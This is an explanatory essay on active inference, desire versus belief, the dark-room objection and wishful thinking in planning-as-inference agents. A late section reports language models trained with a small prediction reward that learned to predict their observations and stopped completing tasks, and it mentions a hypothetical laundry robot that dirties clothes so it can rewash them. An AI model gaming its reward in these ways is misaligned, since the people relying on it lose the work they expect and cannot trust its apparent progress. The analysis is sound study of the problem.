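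For example, suppose a hiker lost in the snow would rather sleep in a hotel than a tent. Pitching the tent is certain to work, while walking on leads to a hotel one time in a thousand and to freezing otherwise. If the hiker assumes they have reached the hotel, they will infer that they walked on, because that is the only way to get there. Active inference avoids explicitly conditioning on the future and instead tries to balance desirability against feasibility by using expected free energy. A hiker who uses it compares g with everything that might happen on the walk, and pitches the tent. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy* nevertheless traces several problems with current formulations of active inference to this approach.

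Christiano's impression is that Friston intends algorithm B, which he is sceptical of. His scepticism is based on observing people and on how implausible the story looks, and he says he has no particular knowledge of the field. He rightly warns against treating evidence that people use A as evidence that they use B. But expected free energy with a separate g fits neither description. The agent plans ahead, as in B, but it measures surprise against g, so a dark room is attractive only if g gives darkness a high probability or the alternatives are worse.

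### Direction of fit

Suppose a weather forecast and a thermostat dial both read 20°C, but the temperature turns out to be 15°C. The forecast was wrong and the forecaster should improve it, whereas the dial wasn't wrong and the heating should come on. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas acting on a desire is supposed to make the world fit it.

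The Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, holds that explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire. Believing that it is raining gives someone no reason to carry an umbrella unless they also want to stay dry. On this theory, desires are not a kind of belief, and only desires can motivate.

Junker and colleagues argue that a separate g is a desire in this sense, whatever active inference researchers call it. A probability distribution gets its direction of fit from its role in the agent. The agent uses g as the standard for choosing plans and doesn't change it in response to evidence about the environment. The prior in an optimistic model is harder to classify, because it both forecasts the agent's observations and motivates the agent to change them.

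### Lewis on desire as belief

An opponent of Hume might accept that desires motivate people but say that a desire is a belief about what is good. David Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), considers a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is affable, sensible and an old friend of one of the voters. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. The friend votes for Meane, believing this would be best all things considered, so a belief about what is good seems to have overridden a desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that a cold desire to hire the best candidate moves the voter.

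Lewis also had a mathematical argument, which Bradley and List (2009) restate in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. It starts with two assumptions:

1. The strength of a desire for p equals the probability that p is good.
2. Learning that p is true doesn't change how strongly one desires it.

If both hold before and after the agent learns p, then learning p cannot change the probability that p is good, so p and the proposition that p is good must be statistically independent. But ordinary learning can make them dependent.

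Suppose the voter thinks there is a 50% chance that Meane will get the job and, independently, a 60% chance that hiring Meane would be good. A reliable colleague then reveals that these are not both true. The probability that hiring Meane would be good falls to 43%, so by the first assumption the voter's desire for it is 0.43. But if the voter then hears that Meane has got the job, the probability that this is good falls to zero, and so does the desire. This violates the second assumption.

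Several philosophers have found ways to avoid this problem. Bradley and List separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good. If an agent treats the two kinds as independent and learns only about what happens, both assumptions can hold. The colleague's remark was about both kinds, so it broke the independence. Bradley and List add that when the two are correlated, there is no good reason to expect desires to stay the same. For example, someone who is bad at sprinting but good at the high jump may hope the high jump matters more for being a good athlete. They might well stop hoping this if they learned they would do well in the sprint.

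Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that the second assumption conflicts with the decision theory Lewis used. Byrne and Hájek (1997) say in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that an anti-Humean can escape Lewis's refutation by adopting a version of causal decision theory, or by replying that it applies only to hyper-idealised agents. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) explore the possibility that what is good depends partly on the agent's state of mind. Lewis's proof therefore doesn't settle whether a desire could be a belief about what is good.

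These replies do little to support the different claim that wanting a thing is the same as expecting it to happen. Suppose the creature used a single distribution for both its beliefs and its goal, and gave "cold" a probability of 0.58. If it then learned that the signal was certain to be "cold", that probability would rise to 1 and the surprise would fall from 0.54 nats to zero. The creature would now want "cold" as much as it could want anything. If its goal were instead a separate distribution g that gave "cold" a probability of 0.1, the news would not change what the creature wants.

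### Whether active inference abolishes desire

An optimistic model can withstand such news only if it is hard to revise, and Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, argues that this creates another problem. He draws on Lewis's view that any values can go with any beliefs. As Junker and colleagues summarise the argument, a prediction such as "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can drive action only if the agent doesn't revise it whenever it goes thirsty. But the agent ought to revise it on learning that the water is contaminated. The weight of 10,000 days that kept a cold winter from changing the creature's goal would also keep a single warning about the water from changing a thirsty creature's prediction.

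The agent could build the exception into its prediction: "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water". But it would need a practically endless list of such exceptions, and it would need most of them before it met the situations they cover. An agent whose desires are separate from its beliefs can just stop wanting the water and keep the rest of its beliefs.

In *Beyond Desire?*, Clark (2020) accepts that one construct plays the role of both belief and desire, and thinks this makes the theory richer. On his account, a desire is a prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. How strongly it motivates depends on its precision, which is the weight the brain gives it relative to other predictions and sensory evidence. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) also start from the idea that the brain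 prioritizes some predictions over others.

Junker and colleagues object that something has to set these priorities. If the agent raises the precision of whichever prediction suits its needs, desire is still part of the theory under another name. They also argue that an agent with only weighted predictions could not choose between two equally good options, like the donkey in the old story that starves between two identical bales of hay. This objection is weaker because a program can pick at random when two scores are equal.

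Some writers go further and say that there are no goals or rewards, only systems that predict their exchanges with the world. Clark called this view a "desert landscape" and resisted it, while Friston has at least sometimes endorsed it. Junker and colleagues reply that the view doesn't follow if the free energy principle only means that we can describe every self-organising system as if it minimised free energy. That description would fit an oil drop as well as a person, and would leave open whether the person's brain contains desires.

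Others hold that active inference still includes desires. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) argue in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* that the decision-making versions contain terms that function as desires, though they aren't labeled that way in the equations. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, a paper on classifying agency in AI systems, write that the theory "explicitly preserves this classical structure" of beliefs and desires. Friston, a coauthor of the 2026 paper, and his colleagues had defined preferred outcomes in 2015 as "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior".

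Wilson and colleagues think separating beliefs from preferences is useful in practice because an observer can then inspect each one on its own. If the creature leaves its coat on the hook, for example, it might believe that the coat is wet or it might want to be cold, and the fix would be different in each case.

In the paper's experiment, a simulated agent had to find cheese and avoid a shock in a T-shaped maze, and it could first visit a cue that revealed where the cheese was. Wilson and colleagues measured how much control the agent believed its actions gave it over its next observation. That amount rose from 1 bit at the start to 1.58 bits after the cue. The result shows that information can increase control, but the researchers had given the agent its preference for cheese, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether preferences in general behave like desires.

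Storing preferences in their own table is not enough to make them desires. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 method by Sajid and co-workers in which an agent learns its preferences by counting what it observes. They imagine such an agent in an Italian village, choosing at random from the only menu. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that it prefers spaghetti, orders it more often still, and ends up eating nothing else. In the simulations by Sajid and co-workers, agents came to seek out obstacles if they had met them more often than the goal.

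Under the same rule, a creature whose nerve registered "cold" on 60% of winter days would end up with a g that gave "cold" a probability of about 0.6, so its goal would come to match what it usually registered. A separate g works as a desire only if evidence about what usually happens doesn't change it, so the rule for updating the table matters more than where the table is stored.

### Prediction, planning and thermostats

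In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes getting out of bed by picturing himself doing so and loading that image into the part of his mind that holds motor plans. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He doesn't try to convince himself that he is more likely to get up than past experience suggests. He calls the image a "pseudo-prediction" because he uses it to control movement, even though past experience partly shapes it.

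Yudkowsky thinks the brain has reused some predictive machinery to send control signals, much as the body uses superoxide, a highly reactive by-product of metabolism, as a signalling molecule. He regards this as a quirk of biology and denies that it reveals "some deep law about prediction and planning being the same thing". His counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that kept prediction and planning separate and beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

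The chess counterexample is enough to show that planning doesn't have to be a kind of prediction. But chess makes the two easier to separate, because its rules supply a perfect world model and both players can see the whole board. They may be harder to separate in other settings.

Yudkowsky also compares equations that add prediction and planning together to a town sign that adds up the town's elevation, population and founding year. The comparison doesn't quite fit expected free energy, because both of its terms are in nats, but their relative weight still depends on the scale of g.

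A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay disagreed in part. The commenter accepted the separation for an agent with a handful of possible actions, but not for someone writing a blog post, who can't consider every possible string of characters and so has to decide piece by piece. To choose whether to aim the post at Alice or at Bob, the writer has to predict whether it will contain a certain idea. When the writer turns to the idea itself, they decide whether to include it. The commenter suspected that other intelligences would also have to switch between predicting their own choices and making them.

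Another commenter added that these predictions can form a loop. Someone starting a project does different groundwork for an ambitious version than for a modest one, so they need to predict which version they will choose. But that choice depends on what the groundwork reveals. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty, because a more intelligent agent is also harder to predict.

The replies show that a planner often needs to forecast its own future choices. Even a chess program does this when it looks ahead, by assuming that it will pick the best-scoring move on its later turns. But it gets that forecast from its scores, and its goal of winning doesn't make it expect a weaker reply from its opponent. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore still holds for forecasts about the rest of the world, but it is much less clear for forecasts about the agent itself, because deciding to do something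 is also good evidence that one will do it.

Steven Byrnes has a different complaint, which is that the word "prediction" has become too broad. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023), he considers a thermostat that switches on a heater, which active inference can describe as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. He asks what would happen if the mechanism were sticky, or if two thermostats controlled one heater. Suppose the two thermostats are set to 18°C and 22°C. If the heater needs a signal from both, it will hold the room at about 18°C. If either signal is enough, it will hold the room at about 22°C. This is easy to work out from how the switches operate, but Byrnes bets that it would be hard to work out from what the thermostats predict.

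A weather-forecasting computer, by contrast, makes explicit predictions. It produces a signal now that is meant to match a different signal later. Byrnes thinks the word "prediction" loses nearly all its meaning if it also covers the thermostat. People then easily forget that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a special ability to build detailed predictive models and use them for planning. A simple thermostat fits none of the three designs, since it has no world model and makes no forecasts, and its "prediction" exists only in an observer's description.

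Byrnes also argues that learning to predict and learning to act are different problems. When the creature predicts it will be fine and then feels cold, it learns what it should have predicted. But if it does nothing and stays cold, the cold doesn't show which action it should have taken, so it has to try different ones. He concludes that the two kinds of learning need at least partly different algorithms, even if one equation covers both.

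Roman Leventov answered point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He argues that ordinary control theory is a very incomplete guide to brains and trained neural networks, which nobody designs part by part. For these systems he wants a more general vocabulary, in which "Goals are just beliefs about the future." He also says that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is a limiting case of active inference. He accepts that brains may solve the two learning problems with separate mechanisms, but he thinks it is useful to study the combined system as well as its parts because the mechanisms share a body and affect each other.

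Byrnes and Leventov are partly answering different questions. Byrnes wants to know what mechanism is inside a system, while Leventov wants a language for comparing systems whose mechanisms we don't know. A general language can be useful for that, but even if it fits a system, that doesn't show the system has beliefs about the future. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* attributes much of the confusion to using one name for both a particular architecture and a general theory of agency.

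Leventov thinks active inference will eventually fail as a general theory because most cognitive systems cannot combine all their beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities. He also suggests treating active inference as inspired by the free energy principle rather than derived from it. On that view, active inference assumes that an agent has preferences and acts on them, so the principle doesn't have to explain where the preferences come from or why they lead to action.

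## The dark-room objection

If an agent acts only to minimise surprise, a dark and silent room looks like its ideal home, because nothing happens there that it couldn't predict. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces this thought to a 1992 footnote by the mathematician David Mumford, who compared perfect prediction of the world to Nirvana. Mumford meant it as an observation, but critics have since made it an argument against surprise minimisation as a theory of animals and people:

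1. Everything a creature does serves to minimise its surprise.
2. Surprise is lowest where every observation is predictable, as in a dark, silent room.
3. So a creature that can reach such a room will go there and stay.
4. Real creatures don't do this.
5. So at least some of what they do serves another purpose.

The fourth line of the argument is true of animals, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a machine. An engineer who builds a surprise minimiser might therefore get an agent that sits in the dark.

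Hunger is an obvious reason for a creature to leave a dark room, but it is hard to explain how that reason could consist of surprise, because the creature can easily predict that it will get hungry. *The Dark Room Problem*, by the psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020), quotes Klein on what a creature lying there with its eyes shut could forecast: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

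### Two rooms and three goals

Whether a dark room is unsurprising depends on the distribution we measure surprise against. Suppose an agent can spend its next step in a dark room or a lit one. In the dark room it is certain to observe "dark". In the lit room it will observe a red lamp or a green lamp, each with probability 0.5, and the colour reveals a hidden state the agent was unsure about. The lit room yields 0.69 nats of information and the dark room none. As before, we score each room by its expected free energy, which is expected surprise minus information, and lower scores are better.

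| Goal distribution | Room | Expected surprise | Information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own forecast | Dark | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| | Lit | 0.69 | 0.69 | **0** |
| Flat: 1/3 for each observation | Dark | 1.10 | 0 | **1.10** |
| | Lit | 1.10 | 0.69 | **0.41** |
| Light-loving: dark 0.02, red 0.49, green 0.49 | Dark | 3.91 | 0 | **3.91** |
| | Lit | 0.71 | 0.69 | **0.02** |

The top two rows describe the agent the objection is about. It has no separate goal, so it measures each plan's surprise against its own forecast for that plan. The dark room wins on expected surprise alone because it has the lower score, 0 against 0.69. Giving credit for information produces only a tie. No plan can beat the dark room, because when the goal equals the forecast, only ambiguity is left in the score, and here ambiguity can't fall below the dark room's score of zero. Curiosity therefore makes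 this agent indifferent between the rooms but gives it no reason to leave the dark one.

With a flat goal, both rooms are equally surprising, so the agent's choice depends on the information term. With the goal that favors light, the agent would choose the lit room even without that term, because the surprise is 0.71 there and 3.91 in the dark room.

To see where each term matters, we can vary the probability that g gives to "dark" and split the rest equally between the lamps. Without credit for information, the agent prefers the lit room if g gives "dark" a probability below one third. With the credit, that threshold rises to one half. So in this example curiosity changes the decision only when g gives "dark" a probability between one third and one half. Outside that range, g alone determines the decision, and it can also favor the dark room. If g gives "dark" 0.98 and each lamp 0.01, the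 scores swap exactly, with 0.02 for the dark room and 3.91 for the lit one.

Curiosity also lasts only while the agent has something to learn. If the lamp never changes colour, a second visit to the lit room teaches the agent nothing. The agent with the flat goal then scores both rooms at 1.10 and has no preference between them. The agent whose goal favours light still prefers the lit room, which it scores at 0.71, compared with 3.91 for the dark room.

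### Creatures that expect light

The best-known reply, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston argues that the objection confuses how variable a creature's sensations are with how surprising they are to that creature, given the model of the world that its body and brain embody. Sensations vary little in a dark room, but a creature built for a rich environment finds them surprising, much as a football fan would be surprised to find the stadium empty, and leaves as soon as it can. Some cave-dwelling animals do live in the dark, and Friston counts them as creatures whose models fit it.

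This also answers the point about hunger, provided that the relevant expectation isn't the creature's forecast for tonight. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* emphasizes the long-run average and argues that error will build up in the dark because we don't expect to be hungry, thirsty or lonely in the long run. The creature can confidently predict that it will be hungry by morning even though hunger is improbable under its standing expectation. But then it has two probability distributions, and the one that makes it leave the room doesn't follow its forecasts.

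*The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) uses the dark room to stand for three problems. The "negative" problem is that surprise minimisers would avoid all stimulation, and Friston's reply resolves it. The "positive" problem is that a creature guided by its expectations might stay in its proper habitat, but it is hard to see why it would play, explore or seize an unexpected opportunity. Sims quotes Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all their life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because being rich would be so improbable. The third problem is triviality.

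Sims responds to the lottery example by arguing that the lifelong expectation of poverty competes with deeper expectations, such as being well fed, which favor taking the ticket. This works only if the deeper expectations don't come from the person's own history, since a history of hunger would teach them to expect hunger. The deeper expectations would have to be innate, which Sims thinks raises another puzzle. If the brain stores them like its other predictions, years of prediction errors should revise them. If the rest of the body fixes them instead, someone has to explain how a stomach takes part in the brain's inference. Sims thinks the free energy principle offers one answer, by treating natural selection as a form of inference that builds expectations into the body over many generations.

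He also describes a simpler solution, in which some of the brain's mechanisms might seek reward directly, without predicting anything, and drive the creature out of the room. That would solve all three problems, but few supporters of the theory want it, because they were attracted by the prospect of explaining perception and action with a single principle.

### The charge of triviality

If a creature can have any expectations, then any behaviour is compatible with minimising surprise. Thornton objected in the original conversation that this seems to make the hypothesis true by definition. Friston agreed that there is a tautology and called it deliberate: "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist." He compared it to natural selection, where creatures exist because they were fit and count as fit because they exist.

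Sun and Firestone think this repeats an old mistake. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, and the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to things that nobody reinforces, such as children imitating the sound of aeroplanes. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this is either false or so flexible that it explains nothing. Sun and Firestone raise the same objection to the claim that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Either people don't have such predictions, or we can invent one for every action after the fact.

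The table supports them, because we can make either room win by choosing g. But utility theory is just as flexible, since for any single choice there is a utility function that makes it the best option. Economists give the theory empirical content by estimating someone's utilities from some choices and using them to predict others. A theory of expectations can have empirical content too, if we fix the expectations in advance. Sims makes a similar defence by comparison with natural selection, which also looks circular in the abstract but is regarded by nearly all biologists as an empirical theory.

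The charge therefore seems right about the general principle and wrong about particular models. *Testable or bust* (Miłkowski and Litwin, 2022) reaches much the same verdict on predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain's main task is to reduce errors in its predictions. It describes predictive processing as a modelling tool with unlimited degrees of freedom, which could help researchers develop theories but doesn't unify them. For an engineer, this flexibility is no more a defect than a programming language's ability to express every program. But the engineer still has to choose g, because the principle of minimising surprise doesn't determine it.

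### Curiosity and long horizons

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) also replied to Sun and Firestone. In *Curious Inferences*, they argue that an agent that wants low prediction error over a long period should learn about its surroundings now, even if doing so brings some surprise. They say that minimising expected free energy involves this, and that the value placed on information follows from the mathematics rather than from an extra drive added to the model. They also regard this as an answer to the charge of triviality, because such models make testable predictions, for instance about where people will move their eyes.

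This argument has a gap if it relies on prediction error alone. Suppose the agent incurs 0.69 nats of surprise when it learns the lamp's colour and can predict it perfectly from then on. Its total surprise is 0.69 nats however long it lives, but it would have been zero if the agent had stayed in the dark. Learning about the outside world reduces later errors only for an agent that is going to be outside, and the argument was supposed to explain why it would go there. Something else has to penalise the dark room or make the information valuable in itself. Expected free energy does the latter, but the top rows of the table show that this only produces a tie with staying in the dark unless the agent also has a goal distribution that differs from its forecast. In their later work on maximising and matching, Millidge, Seth and Buckley, who also signed this letter, traced curiosity to an agent's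 attempt to match such a goal.

An agent with the flat goal that can randomise between the two rooms matches its goal best by spending a third of its steps in the dark. All three observations are then equally frequent, and its score falls to zero. The agent therefore has a quota of time in the dark room, like the drone's quota of late parcels. Sims reports a related reply by Schwartenbeck and co-workers, who argue that agents will visit several states when none is clearly better than the rest. That would explain some movement between the rooms, but the agent would still spend part of its time in the dark.

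In their 2020 rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that nobody has said how long the long run is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and each would lead to different predictions about behaviour. They also point out that people do things when they have little or nothing left to learn, such as replaying favourite songs and rereading poems they know by heart. A terminally ill patient may finally take the trip they always wanted, though any knowledge they gain will soon be useless. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail, and called such behaviour distinctive but rare. Sun and Firestone reply that it is a large part of what makes a human life worth living.

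A favourite song, like a lamp whose colour the agent already knows, provides little new information. The search for information therefore can't explain why people listen to it again. A goal distribution can, by giving the song a high probability, but whether this explains the behaviour or only redescribes it is the triviality question again.

### Controlled optimism

Friston and Clark, who took part in the 2012 conversation, also replied to Sun and Firestone in *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020). The paper argues that creatures leave dark rooms because they have optimistic models, which keep predicting adequate blood sugar even in a famine. The optimism is "controlled" because it gives way when its predictions fail too badly. A child who thinks she is brilliant at mathematics, and then does poorly, lowers her expectation, and what had worked as a goal becomes an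 ordinary belief. A prediction's precision, or weight, can come from evolution, habit or other people. In a hunger striker, a political commitment temporarily outweighs the expectation of being fed.

Another reply is that creatures expect to reduce their errors at a certain rate and do better when they beat it. A dark room leaves no error to reduce, so a richer environment is more attractive. This would certainly get the creature out, but it replaces the original objective with a different one. An agent that cared about the rate of improvement would have a reason to seek out confusion in order to clear it up.

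Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room", with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else it takes to keep every bodily variable where the creature expects it. They doubt that anyone would stay. Supporters could add optimistic expectations about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone object that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, while someone else predicts a feast. The theory was supposed to replace desires with predictions, but it would then be using desires to choose the predictions. This objection applies directly to *Attachment* (2025), whose answer to the dark-room problem is that "the predictions we can make are constrained by their desirability". The paper proposes that brain regions biased towards desirable predictions lack the layer of cells that would receive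 error signals. This might explain why such predictions are hard to revise, but it doesn't explain what makes them desirable.

Their other objection concerns pessimistic predictions. Suppose you are going out for the evening and predict, knowing yourself, that you will drink too much. If predictions drive action, this one should make you drink too much, and friends who heard it should encourage you, to keep their own prediction errors low. In fact, people who expect to drink too much ask their friends to keep an eye on them.

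An agent whose goal g is separate from its world model avoids this problem. Suppose the world model gives overdrinking a probability of 0.8 on an ordinary evening and 0.3 if friends are watching, while g gives it 0.1. The expected surprise against g is 1.86 nats without the friends and 0.76 with them, so the agent asks them to watch because it predicts that it would probably drink too much otherwise. The drawback is theoretical. Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing has to choose between explaining all of agency and using only belief-like states, and the dark-room and drinking examples both suggest that they are right.

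### What the agent has to compute

In his 2018 paper, Klein argues that attempts to answer the objection within predictive coding, where the brain passes on only the errors in its predictions, are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. A few fixed predictions are easy to compute with but get behaviour wrong, as in the contaminated water case. Getting behaviour right takes a long list of conditional predictions. Junker and colleagues say this is because the agent has no way to represent the value of its options. With just 20 yes-or-no conditions, the list has to cover more than a million combinations.

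Klein allows that the free energy principle might avoid the dilemma, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real animals. He concludes, more optimistically, that real creatures might embody their motives in many ways, including in their bodies and surroundings.

Klein (2020) argues in an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing*, that correcting a model from error signals can be too slow. If you open your front door and find an elephant, your brain has to replace its model of the living room. If the error signal indicates only that the model is wrong, the brain has to try alternatives one by one. With a thousand possibilities, this would take about 500 guesses on average, whereas ten bits would be enough to identify the right one. If the signal carries enough information to identify the elephant, the brain could have sent that information instead of an error. Klein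 accepts that error signals are sometimes worth using, for example in learning from rewards, but a creature facing a lion may not have time for them.

Both arguments are about brains that run on prediction errors alone. An agent that keeps g separate and scores plans against it can represent value, so it avoids the million-line list, but it has to do the computation that planning requires.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and attributed the paradox mainly to a different assumption, the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. This is partly right if the agent has a single distribution, because an accurate one will predict darkness in a dark room and leave the agent nothing to act on. But in the two-room example, all three agents in the table forecast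 both rooms perfectly and the light-loving one still leaves the dark, which suggests that accuracy isn't the cause. The first agent has no reason to leave because it uses its forecast as its goal. Giving up accuracy to fix that would be a serious loss, especially in a machine whose forecasts people want to rely on.

### Dark rooms for designed agents

Researchers have built agents much like the one at the top of the table. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded simulated agents for reaching states that were probable given the states they had already seen in that episode, so each agent's goal was a running record of its own past. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static world such an agent may find a trivial solution, the dark room. They chose unstable worlds, which become disordered whether or not the agent acts. There the agents learned to play Tetris, avoid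 fireballs in the video game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling, without a reward for the task.

In one test, enemies chased the agent through a haunted house with a safe room at the far end. To reach the room, the agent had to pass through doors in unpredictable places, which meant accepting more surprise at first. The safe room was effectively a dark room, and going there was the right choice. These agents behaved usefully because the researchers had picked worlds where keeping things orderly also meant doing well. In Tetris, for example, an agent can't keep the board stable for long without clearing rows.

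In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Because the models seldom succeeded at first, they also got a small reward at each step if they had become better at predicting features of their next observation, such as where they would be. The models ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks, even though the extra reward could never exceed 0.1 over a whole episode, compared with 10 for completing the task. Across all the environments and model sizes, eleven runs with this reward collapsed.

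The cause was a step in the training method that compares attempts within a group and divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, but two receive a prediction reward of 0.01 and the other two receive 0.03. After the division, the attempts with the higher reward score +1 and the others score −1. Cutting the prediction reward to a tenth doesn't change these scores, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. So when every attempt in a group failed, a tiny bonus affected training about as much as a real success would have. When Wang removed only the division, performance returned to the level of models trained without the prediction reward.

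These models had a good goal, but they collapsed because a badly scaled prediction reward outweighed it. The relative weight of the two terms created this dark room. Wang also tried teaching the models to predict through an ordinary training loss, which corrects a prediction without rewarding the action that made it easy. In the household simulation, this did not harm the medium-sized model, but two of three runs with the largest one still collapsed. It didn't clearly help either, since training on meaningless text worked at least as well.

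Agents that don't aim to predict well can also have a dark room. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses the term for any state in which an agent's internal reward is high, and gives the example of a hypothetical laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so that it can wash them again.

For a designed agent, then, most of the objection depends on who chooses g and how. Thornton illustrated this in 2012 with four imaginary camera robots at a football match. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture, and all of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another expects pictures to consist of blobs and does nothing. A third finds the blob's lack of texture surprising and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The last one works out that the blob is an elephant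 and flees.

Friston answered that one of these robots will have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark rightly doubted this, because somebody first has to say what job the robots are for and over what period to judge them. At the moment in question, the robot that does nothing has the least surprise, but it is no use to a broadcaster. A designer would choose the robot that films the match best, and that standard comes from outside the theory. Evolution gave animals such a standard by removing the ones that starved in the dark, but a machine's designer has to write it down.

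The goal distribution g is easy to write badly. Suppose a designer thinks only about safety and gives a delivery drone a goal with probability 0.999 on "no crash" and 0.001 on "crash". A flight that crashes one time in a hundred has an expected surprise of 0.070 nats and yields 0.056 nats of information, so it scores 0.014. Staying in the hangar scores 0.001, and lower is better. The drone will therefore stay in the hangar, its equivalent of the dark room, until someone adds parcel delivery to g.

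## How wanting an outcome can distort the world model

Pursuing a goal can make an agent's forecasts wrong, even when the goal is sensible. This is wishful thinking, which means giving an outcome a higher probability because one wants it. It differs from the problem of a badly chosen goal, which may keep a drone in its hangar even though it forecasts every flight correctly.

Theories of ideal rationality usually assume that desires don't affect beliefs. For example, *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) ranks situations separately by plausibility and desirability, and assumes that the two rankings are independent. In an agent that plans by inference, desires can distort beliefs because the goal enters the calculation where evidence normally goes. This differs from sensor tampering, because the sensors can be working correctly, and from a deliberately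 biased forecast, because the agent has no other, more accurate belief.

### A bridge that may have washed away

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a village across a river. After a flood in the night, the robot thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the bridge is still up. Heading for the bridge succeeds only if it is up. The long way round succeeds with probability 0.9 either way. A robot that compares these chances will take the long way.

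In planning as inference, the robot instead assumes that it has succeeded and infers what would explain that success. Suppose it initially treats both actions as equally likely.

| Bridge | Action | Probability | Probability with success | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Cross | 0.25 | 0.25 | 36% |
| Up | Long way | 0.25 | 0.225 | 32% |
| Down | Cross | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Down | Long way | 0.25 | 0.225 | 32% |

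Among the successes, the bridge is up in 68% and the robot crosses it in 36%. Both figures are correct on the assumption that the robot arrives. If we learned tomorrow that it had arrived, we should raise our probability for the bridge to 0.68. But the robot hasn't arrived yet and nobody has looked at the bridge, so we have no reason to raise it now.

So far this does limited harm. The long way still has the larger share, so a robot that picks the more probable action chooses correctly. If it chooses at random in proportion to these shares, it succeeds 76% of the time instead of 90%.

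The problem gets worse if the robot stores 0.68 as its belief that the bridge is up. The next time it plans, the same calculation raises the probability to 0.82, and the time after that to 0.904. Each round multiplies the odds that the bridge is up by about 2.1, although the robot has received no evidence. After three rounds the bridge looks safer than the long way, so even a robot that went back to comparing chances of success would try to cross, and it would fail half the time.

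### Why forgetting the assumption isn't enough

An agent can prevent this build-up by dropping the assumption of success after planning, but its plan can still be bad, as it was for the hiker who assumed they had reached the hotel. The danger is greatest when some failures are much worse than others.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Sergey Levine, 2018) describes the standard framework, often called control as inference. It adds an imaginary yes-or-no signal to every step, which reads "optimal" with probability e to the power of the reward. (Rewards are zero or negative here, so that this is a valid probability.) The agent assumes that every signal was "optimal" and infers its actions from that. This works well in a world without chance. In an uncertain world, the agent values an action by averaging e to the power of each possible value and taking the logarithm,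 instead of averaging the values themselves, so one very good possibility can outweigh many terrible ones.

Suppose the bridge is up with probability only 0.1. Crossing it carries no penalty, but if it is down the robot ends up in the river, with a penalty of 10. The long way has a certain penalty of 3. Heading for the bridge has an expected penalty of 9, three times that of the long way. But the average of e to the power of minus the penalty is 0.100 for the bridge and 0.050 for the long way, so the robot heads for the bridge with probability 67%. Within that plan, it is more than 99.9% sure that the bridge is up.

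Sergey Levine's explanation of the mistake is that the agent acts as if it could control both itself and the world, with a penalty for departing from how the world really works. Here, the penalty for pretending that the bridge is up is the surprise of that event, 2.3 nats, which is less than the penalty of 3 for taking the long way.

### Holding the world fixed

The standard fix is to hold the probabilities in the agent's world model fixed and infer only its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation. The agent then maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions. In the last example, the bridge's probability stays at 0.1, and the probability that the agent heads for it falls from 67% to 0.25%.

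Suppose that in the original example success is worth 10 points more than failure. Conditioning on success still makes the robot head for the bridge 36% of the time, and a larger reward would not lower this. The repair, which holds the world fixed, reduces the figure to 1.8%, and it approaches zero as the reward grows.

Much of the appeal of planning as inference was that one could write down a model and answer questions using only the ordinary rules of probability. With this repair, someone also has to specify which parts of the model belong to the agent and which to the world. Sergey Levine calls this departure "a bit unsatisfying", but shows that it is still a recognised form of approximate inference, in which the agent looks for the closest match to the ideal distribution that it can reach by changing only its policy.

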